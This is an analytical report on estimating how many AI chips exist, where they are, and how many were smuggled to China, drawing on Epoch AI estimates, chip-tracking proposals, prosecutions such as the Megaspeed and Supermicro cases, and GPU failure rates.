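The government records are procurement contracts. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips in that period for about $1.7 million, or $30,000 each. Many were part of large orders covering many products and vendors. One contract was for four A100s, which the US has barred from China since October 2022, and listed their purpose as a communications management platform. Another document was a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards that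 a university had not yet awarded. A tender shows that the buyer wanted the chips and expected to be able to get them, but not that they arrived.

Without serial numbers, it is hard to prove that the chips leaving a country are the same ones that entered it. In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS (2024) found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The same company sent "similar server hardware" to a recipient in Beijing. This is good evidence of a route and a reason to visit the company. But an investigator compiling an inventory would need to know whether those particular servers had moved from Vietnam to China, and "similar" isn't enough to establish that.

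*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (All Eyes on Wagner, 2025) used the same method and found even less, identifying six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. Public trade data seems useful for finding routes and suspects but very poor for counting chips.

### Estimating output from serial numbers

Serial numbers can help with a count even when nobody has the full list. In the Second World War, the Allies estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks and their parts. If a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, and investigators see a random sample of *k* products, the highest of which has the number *m*, the estimated total is:

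*N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1*

Suppose investigators find five tanks numbered 17, 34, 48, 71 and 80. The formula gives an estimate of 80 × 1.2 − 1 = 95. The sample is missing 75 of the numbers up to 80, an average of 15 before each tank found. There is probably a similar gap above the highest number, so the formula adds 15 to 80.

According to a 1947 account by the economists Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, the method estimated 327 tanks a month for August 1942, close to the 342 that German records later showed. Ordinary intelligence had put the number at 1,550.

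For chips, a small sample could in theory be enough. If inspectors read 100 random serials from a production run and the highest was 990,000, the estimated total would be about 999,900. The typical error is roughly *N/k*, or 1% here, which would be far smaller than the 15% to 25% errors in Epoch AI's estimates for single Nvidia generations.

But the formula works only if the numbers are consecutive, and chip serials may not be. Manufacturers often build a factory code and a date into a serial number, and they may reserve blocks of numbers that they never use up. If one factory uses the numbers 1 to 60,000 and another uses 100,001 to 160,000, they have made 120,000 boards, but the formula would give about 160,000. If both factories start from 1 and the investigator overlooks the factory code, the estimate would be 60,000. Nvidia's GPU ID is a long string of letters and digits with no obvious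 order, so the formula doesn't work on it.

The sample also has to be random. Inspectors who visit only data centers will miss the newest chips, which are still at the assembler, so the highest serial number they find will be too low.

Nvidia's ledger would make the tank formula unnecessary for Nvidia's chips, if investigators trusted the ledger. They could test it by reading the serial numbers of 1,000 randomly chosen chips in data centers and looking each one up. If 20 weren't listed, the ledger would be missing about 2% of the chips in those buildings, with a likely range of 1% to 3%. This test works whether or not the serial numbers are consecutive. The tank formula is more promising for Huawei, which publishes no count and may never share its records, but someone would first have to work out how Huawei numbers its Ascend chips.

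### Checking a chip's location over a network

An investigator who can identify and locate a chip today doesn't need every invoice since it left the factory. The usual proposal is ping-based location verification. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, which sets a limit on the chip's distance:

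*maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. It could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in China. A slow reply is much less informative, since the chip could be far away or the network could be congested.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about *Tracking AI Chips*, a report he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared five kinds of checks: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes pings and GPS. Only physical inspections and pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, the four criteria for a method to qualify.

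The CSET researchers then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. That result is strong, but it covers only the detection of diverted chips, and an inventory requires more than that. CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two neighboring data centers or, in some cases, Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor just across the strait.

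Pings also miss chips that aren't running, so they reveal little during shipping and warehousing (Avellar, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). This gap is large, because between a fifth and two-fifths of the world's AI computing capacity was not yet in use at the end of 2025. Avellar suggests using pings as a first check and following up anomalies with a video or on-site inspection.

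All of these checks can be fooled. People can change labels, stage a video or falsify a reported location. An inspection shows only what was in the building that day, and CNAS cites a smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data center for inspectors to see before shipping them to China. Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes instead identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. It also needs an earlier measurement of each GPU for comparison, which probably nobody has for the millions already sold.

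### Nvidia's monitoring program

Nvidia introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) describes it as a free service that displays a customer's GPUs around the world, monitors their health and uses cryptography to verify their integrity. It assesses their location using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

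Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency. Nvidia will also continue to check customer sites after delivery.

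The software covers just over 100,000 data center GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, and a smaller share of today's total. Coverage should grow, but Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of models and no penalty for companies that refuse. The announcement doesn't mention hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI chips, or American neoclouds.

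Nvidia may be able to do more than it has announced. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, co-sponsored a bill to require location checks. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said of the bill's requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this", but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

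Foster's account is secondhand, but other evidence supports it. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, independent experts agreed with him that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported that two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks the location of its own TPUs across its data centers. If so, Google has something close to a live inventory of the chips that outsiders find hardest to count. None of this suggests that Nvidia has a record of where its chips have been. Foster was describing what Nvidia could build, and tracking that began in 2027 wouldn't show who had a chip in 2024.

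Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed a lot. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that at the December 2026 hearing Huang defended the company's compliance but said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Nvidia now presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling, though it had earlier declined to say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

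Nvidia has objected to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of Foster's bill, says the bill would require none of these. Nvidia still has a commercial reason to be careful. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator questioned the company in the summer of 2025 about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in the H20.

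Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that a GPU's location means little unless you know who uses it. A server in Singapore, for example, could be working for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China. The feasibility argument looks weaker now that Nvidia is requiring such a system. The argument about users is right, and not knowing the user is a serious problem for export control, but it matters less for an inventory of chips, holders and sites.

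Other critics think Nvidia should have known more. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that the hearings did not establish how many chips went to China but did point to "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia. He wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to determine how many chips went to which data centers. Fleet Intelligence can't replace that work, because buyers with something to hide are the least likely to run it.

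### Filling gaps in old records

Live checks would be most useful combined with Nvidia's ledger. Suppose the ledger lists the serial numbers of 1,000,000 Blackwells, 930,000 respond from known sites, and owners can show that another 40,000 are in storage or under repair. Investigators would then only need to trace the other 30,000. They could use the assemblers' records to sort these by first buyer and start with the companies that bought the most of them. Some of the 30,000 would be broken or disconnected, so a missing response wouldn't by itself prove that a chip had been diverted.

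This approach works worst for the oldest chips, which have had the most time to change hands. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on a form of attestation that works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. That would exclude all of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs.

Owners of Hoppers could still export a list of serial numbers with nvidia-smi, and inspectors could compare a random sample with the labels on the boards. If 1% of the entries were false, inspectors who checked 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. To catch chips that an owner has left off the list, inspectors would have to pick boards at random in the data hall and look for their serial numbers on the list.

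## How many chips left the recorded path?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. At the top of the interval, their share of China's capacity would be more than half.

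The world total includes the smuggled chips because Nvidia's revenue includes their sale, but the ownership data attributes them to the wrong owners. In the ownership table for the end of 2025, the Chinese row covers only official purchases, so most of the smuggled chips would fall under "Everyone else" and make up about a fifth of that row. Epoch AI added an estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data on April 30, 2026.

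### Adding up the known cases

Epoch made the estimate in two ways. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went astray outside China:

*smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ detection rate*

The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch's list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Servers made by Supermicro account for 141,000 of those H100-equivalents, and chips imported by the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed account for 111,000. The other ten cases total 30,000, and the smallest involves a college student with six chips.

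Epoch doesn't assume that all these chips reached China. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and anywhere from none to all of the Megaspeed chips. The middle of each range, plus the ten small cases, gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to 153,000. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

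| Detection rate | Smuggled H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Every row uses the same evidence, but the highest estimate is eight times the lowest. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's main text gives a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, though a footnote gives 60% as the upper end. Epoch also calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. That seems too strong, since 5% of this method's results fall below 180,000.

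The 25% detection rate is based on other crimes. Epoch cites rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and argues that chip smuggling resembles these more than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals, while seizing a package of drugs exposes only that package. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips, which would require knowing how many were smuggled in total.

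A low detection rate also magnifies mistakes in individual cases. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips turned up in a warehouse in Malaysia, the total in the 25% row would fall from 612,000 to about 430,000. If all of them had gone to China, it would rise to about 790,000.

New cases have appeared since April. In the autumn, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. If those servers moved in 2024 or 2025, they belong in Epoch's list, but the detection rate should then rise too, because a larger share of the smuggling has come to light. Keeping the rate at 25% would wrongly raise the estimate with each new case.

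### Counting the sellers

Epoch's other method starts inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and sellers advertise:

*smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share sold through such sellers*

The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of smuggled chips in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops selling them a month later. Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters were counting. Sales per seller are much less certain, at 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the geometric means of the 2024 ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, gives around 118,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, so the total for 2024 would be roughly 144,000.

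The true total could be much higher, because one seller with 12,000 chips adds as much to it as eight average sellers. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the reseller Gate of the Era had sold about $400 million of hardware, out of more than $1 billion sold on the black market in three months. Epoch raises its upper limit on sales per seller for that period.

Sellers' own figures are an unreliable basis for a count, because two brokers can advertise the same servers and a broker can advertise servers he only hopes to get. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces (CNAS 2025). Where sellers gave their stock, the average was around 1,200 GPUs for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. The listings together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data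 patchy and probably unreliable.

The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averages the random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the known cases, and gets a combined median of 660,000. This is still closer to the resale figure because both sets of draws include a few very high values, which raise the median when the draws are averaged.

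Averaging the two methods' estimates also narrows the interval, which is justified only if their errors are mostly independent. But five cases appear in both of Epoch's lists, and Epoch can't tell how much of the Financial Times's $1 billion came from the same Supermicro servers that prosecutors describe. A range of 180,000 to 2.3 million would be safer for planning an inspection.

### Earlier estimates and a check from trade data

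Epoch compares its results with two earlier estimates. CNAS covered 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started its 2025 estimate from the CNAS figure.

| Median estimate | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

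The single-year medians don't add up exactly to the medians for both years combined because the ranges are so lopsided. For 2024, the CNAS interval runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips.

Epoch's count is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in computing capacity. Epoch assumes that more of the 2024 chips were Hoppers and fewer were old A100s, and that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells. The agreement on chip numbers isn't strong confirmation, since Epoch took its ranges for sellers and their sales largely from CNAS.

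Customs totals are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Importers in China have less reason to hide these servers than exporters in Malaysia do. The $3.2 billion gap would cover around 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average in Epoch's figures for the Supermicro case. Black-market prices can be twice as high, which would halve the number. Customs offices can also disagree for innocent reasons, for example when goods pass through Hong Kong and each office records a different trading partner. Still, the gap is good evidence that a large trade existed on this one route.

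### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case is a small material balance. Bloomberg reported the figures in December 2025, using customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia for the imports:

| Megaspeed | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Imported from 2023 to November 2025 | at least 136,000 |
| Found by Nvidia at Megaspeed's sites | about 86,000 |
| Unexplained difference | about 50,000 |

More than a third of the imports are unexplained, but this doesn't prove that those chips went to China. Chips would also look missing if they arrived after Nvidia's count, were in storage, or were at a site Nvidia didn't visit. An investigator would also have to check that both figures count GPUs the same way. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, so if the import figure counted dies and Nvidia counted packages, that alone would explain at least 34,000 of the missing 50,000. There is no sign that this happened, but Jensen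 Huang's slide did cause confusion between dies and packages.

Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Crypto News Navigator. But in November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice Departments disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

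Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating whether Megaspeed and other companies made false declarations when they bought servers, and whether the servers were sent on from Malaysia. In February 2026, its police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, though they concluded that she had knowingly understated her role in the company. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the investigation of the company would continue (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

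On November 23, 2026, the US added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to sell them controlled goods. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not say a diversion occurred.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The census could settle much of the case if it lists serial numbers and investigators compare them with the suppliers' ledgers. A total alone would be much less useful, because it wouldn't show whether the chips in the building were the ones Megaspeed had imported.

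### Supermicro

The largest American prosecution concerns servers from a manufacturer that the indictment doesn't name. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) describes it as widely believed to be Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. They allege that the three used a company in Southeast Asia, called "Company-1" in the indictment, as a false buyer for servers that went on to China. Epoch believes that Company-1 and Megaspeed are different companies.

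*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, values all of Company-1's purchases from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 at $2.5 billion, the figure news reports usually give for the scheme. The only specific amount that prosecutors say reached China is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege in the indictment that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went there, but they give no number.

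Epoch converts $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips. At the same price per chip, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 141,000 for $2.5 billion.

The courts have established much less. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. His plea establishes his own guilt, but not Liaw's or the number of servers that reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Ron Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about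 the scheme.

In August 2026, Taiwan also indicted nine people over forged documents for server exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The nine reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees.

Some smaller cases are better documented. Epoch's count of 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global comes from a plea deal. But those chips account for under 1% of the computing capacity in Epoch's list of cases, so counting only proven diversions would miss nearly all of the smuggling.

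### The first false buyer

If the allegations are correct, the manufacturer's ledger probably had the right model, quantity, price and date for every server sold to Company-1, but the end user it listed was false. Sales records are generally accurate up to the first buyer who lies about where the chips are going. After that, the investigator has only that buyer's paperwork.

This makes the accurate part of the ledger useful to investigators. Once they identify a false buyer, they can look up the serial numbers of every chip it bought, including those in shipments that nobody questioned at the time. They would also know not to trust those chips' recorded locations.

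Other evidence can identify some of the later transfers. Prosecutors say the defendants used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China they should go. An inventory based on such messages would show where each batch was delivered, but not whether the customer later resold it.

Governments probably also know about more cases than Epoch does. Epoch notes a long gap between the US hold on shipments to Company-1 and the public indictment, and other investigations may still be secret. Opening governments' investigation files would add cases to the list and improve estimates of the detection rate.

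Prosecutors in the case also allege that the defendants showed auditors thousands of non-working replicas in place of real servers that were already in China. Inspectors who only count servers and read labels may not catch this. They would have to switch on a random sample of the servers and run the cryptographic check on each chip in it.

### Chips rented to Chinese companies abroad

Epoch's figure of 660,000 covers only hardware that physically entered China. Chinese companies also rent AI chips in other countries, which US rules have generally allowed. A planned cluster in Malaysia would let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, use 500 Nvidia racks containing 36,000 Blackwell chips and worth about $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud would own and operate them, according to Tom's Hardware.

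At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips would equal 90,000 H100s, about a seventh of Epoch's estimate for all smuggling. They would be in Malaysia under Aolani's name, as recorded, so adding them to the smuggling total would be a mistake.

A cloud company suspected of smuggling may also run a lawful rental business. Megaspeed reportedly rents capacity to the Chinese company Alibaba at many of its sites in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers may therefore be using some of the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found, but those GPUs are not missing. ChinaTalk argues that the US needs rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, because otherwise the US government can't know how much computing power China uses.

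In November 2026, the US Commerce Department also introduced a rule to limit Chinese companies' access to AI chips in data centers abroad. The rule requires licenses to export advanced AI chips to customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). License applications should give officials a record of new chips going to those five countries, but they won't cover the chips already there.

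## How many of the chips ever made still exist and work?

Nvidia sold roughly 11 million AI chips from 2022 to 2025. If 1% to 10% of them stopped working each year, 9.4 million to 10.7 million still worked at the start of 2026. Evidence from large clusters suggests the higher number, but owners rarely publish how many chips they have replaced, sold or scrapped.

An owner may remove a chip because it has failed, or because a newer one would do more work with the same power. Chips replaced by newer models usually still work, so an inventory should list them as in storage or with a new owner rather than delete them.

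### How often chips fail

Estimates of GPU failure rates usually come from Meta's training run for Llama 3.1, which used 16,384 H100s for 54 days. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, including 148 times for faulty GPUs and 72 for faults in their memory, according to Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer. At the combined rate for those two causes, 100 GPUs would cause about nine stoppages a year. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta was counting interruptions, not dead GPUs, though people often repeat the figure as a 9% failure rate. After most memory errors, the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare and the job restarts.

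Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, or about 18% a year. That rate seems to count all 419 stoppages in the training run it is based on, even those caused by software bugs and network cables. The run took about 21 million GPU-hours, which is about 50,700 per stoppage. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported monthly hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% in its AI clusters, and many of these failures needed repair by the vendor.

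Counts of replaced GPUs are far lower. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.4% and 0.8% a year. The A100s logged 14,821 serious errors over the 895 days, about 3,700 for each GPU replaced.

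With so few replacements, the true rate could be from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's GPUs were busy only about half the time, so chips in a commercial cluster may wear out faster. But Zeoli reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, an older Nvidia model, at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and that only 0.4% had a double-bit error, a serious memory fault.

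Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge machine with 18,688 GPUs, did much worse. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) reports that Titan was losing 12 GPU nodes a day at the worst point, and that the laboratory had replaced about 9,500 GPUs by July 2017. The loss rate of about 30% a year in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, comes from Titan. That rate is a poor guide to AI chips in general because the cause was a manufacturing defect on the card that holds the chip, but it shows that one bad batch can cause heavy losses.

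| Evidence | Event counted | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's clusters | Hardware failures | 24–60% |
| Titan | GPU failures, many from one defect | about 30% |
| Llama 3.1 run, Epoch AI's figure | Apparently all unplanned stoppages | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 run | Stoppages from GPUs or their memory | 9% |
| Delta, H100s | GPUs replaced | 0.8% |
| Delta, A100s | GPUs replaced | 0.4% |

### Repairs, warranty replacements and spares

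Counting repair tickets also overstates losses. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 41% of tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs concerned hardware faults. Each ticket lists the GPU, the type of fault and the time it occurred, but some have no closing time, so an investigator couldn't always tell whether the GPU went back into service.

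According to *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), technicians at Meta replaced the hardware in only 2.9% of repair events for the company's own network cards and 6.7% for cards from vendors. Often they only had to take the card out and put it back in.

A swap log would be much more useful to an investigator, especially if it recorded the serial numbers of the GPUs removed and installed. Meta tracks a hardware-swap rate for its Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), so it must keep something close to such a log. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues publicly released the Titan supercomputer's GPU history and service files with *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020).

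Replacements can push a production count well above the number of working chips. Oak Ridge needed about 28,200 GPUs to keep Titan's 18,688 places filled, so a count of every GPU made for the machine would have been 51% too high by mid-2017. For AI chips, the size of this error depends on how they are counted. A free warranty replacement brings in no revenue, so an estimate based on revenue leaves it out and still matches the number of working chips. A count from packaging records includes both the original chip and its replacement, so the investigator has to subtract the broken one.

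Spare chips work but may sit idle. Cui and colleagues calculate that keeping a large job available 99.9% of the time on GPUs like Delta's would take about 5% extra capacity. A job that needs a million GPUs would then need about 50,000 spares, which an inspector who counted only busy machines could miss.

### When owners stop using working chips

Since 2017, the large cloud companies have lengthened the server lifetimes in their depreciation schedules. Amazon raised its figure from three years in 2017 to six in 2024, and Alphabet and Microsoft raised theirs from four to six in 2023, according to theCUBE Research.

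In January 2025, Amazon cut the depreciation period for some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, which added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation (Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*). Meta lengthened its period to 5.5 years the same month, which reduced depreciation by $2.92 billion (Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*). Microsoft and Alphabet were still using six years in June 2026, according to 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*.

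Amazon and Meta both buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, so the difference probably has more to do with their plans than with how fast the chips break. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million in late 2024 for retiring some equipment early. The newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet reported that Amazon attributed both changes to faster technology development, particularly in AI.

Investors disagree about whether these periods are too long. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. A critic in Fortune (2026) also argues that GPUs stop paying for themselves well before the five or six years that companies assume. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, isn't persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. The dispute matters less for counting chips than for investors, because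 a chip still exists after it stops earning a profit.

Some old chips stay in use longer than six years. Zeoli reports that Microsoft's cloud stopped offering V100s in September 2025, after eight years, and that Google's cloud dropped its last P100s a year later, after nine. Alphabet's infrastructure chief said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029. A100s are still worth running because each costs about $0.40 an hour to run and rents for $1.02 to $1.58. These examples don't show what share of the original chips lasted that long, because a cloud company can keep renting out V100s from a shrinking pool.

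In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from used parts and ran it for a year. The V100 cost $10,000 at launch, about $200 when they bought theirs in 2024, and $60 by March 2026. The cluster could run a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though it used far more electricity than new hardware for the same output. They stress-tested the GPUs first and rejected unsuitable ones, so the result doesn't show what share of used V100s work.

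A working chip is probably most likely to drop out of the records when it is resold. The seller removes it from the asset register, and the buyer may be too small to have one. Cao and colleagues expect each upgrade cycle to put millions of used GPUs on the market. Rajgopal (2026) describes the market for used AI chips as thin in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* Both could be right, since owners have so far had little reason to sell chips that are only a year or two old.

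### How many chips survive at different loss rates

The number of chips left from one year's sales is:

*surviving chips = chips sold × (1 − annual loss rate)^(years since sale)*

The sales figures in the table are Nvidia's yearly compute revenue divided by Epoch AI's prices, with a rough guess at each year's mix of models. Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so the average chip sold in "2025" was about six months old in January 2026, and the average chip from "2022" was three and a half years old.

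| Year of sale | Chips sold (millions) | Left at 1% a year | Left at 10% a year | Left at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 1.56 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| 2024 | 4.0 | 3.94 | 3.42 | 2.34 |
| 2025 | 4.4 | 4.38 | 4.17 | 3.68 |
| Total | 10.9 | 10.75 | 9.44 | 6.94 |

The 1% rate is close to Delta's replacement rate, and the 30% rate is Titan's. The 10% rate is a pessimistic allowance for failures and scrapping combined. Cumulative sales exceed the number of working chips by only about 150,000 at the 1% rate, but by 4 million at the 30% rate.

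The error is smaller when measured in computing capacity, because the newest chips are the most powerful. The chips in the table total about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. 90% of that capacity would survive if 10% of chips were lost each year, and 73% would survive if 30% were. Epoch AI's choice to leave retirements out of its totals is therefore reasonable if the loss rate is 1% a year, but not if it is 30%.

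Retiring chips at a fixed age would also have had little effect so far. If every owner had scrapped chips at three years old, only those sold in 2022, which make up 8% of the chips and 2% of the capacity, would have been gone by January 2026. By January 2028, the same rule would remove all 6.5 million chips sold through 2024, so a later inventory will need much better retirement records.

### Why recent records matter most

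Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. At a steady pace, the share of today's capacity that already existed *t* months ago is:

*share = 2^(−t ÷ doubling time in months)*

With a doubling time of seven months, the total from 28 months ago is one-sixteenth of today's, or about 6%. If the records from before then were wrong by a fifth, today's total would be off by only about 1%. Growth may be slower, since Epoch's newer totals show only that capacity at least doubled in 2025. With a doubling time of 12 months, the share from 28 months ago would be 20%.

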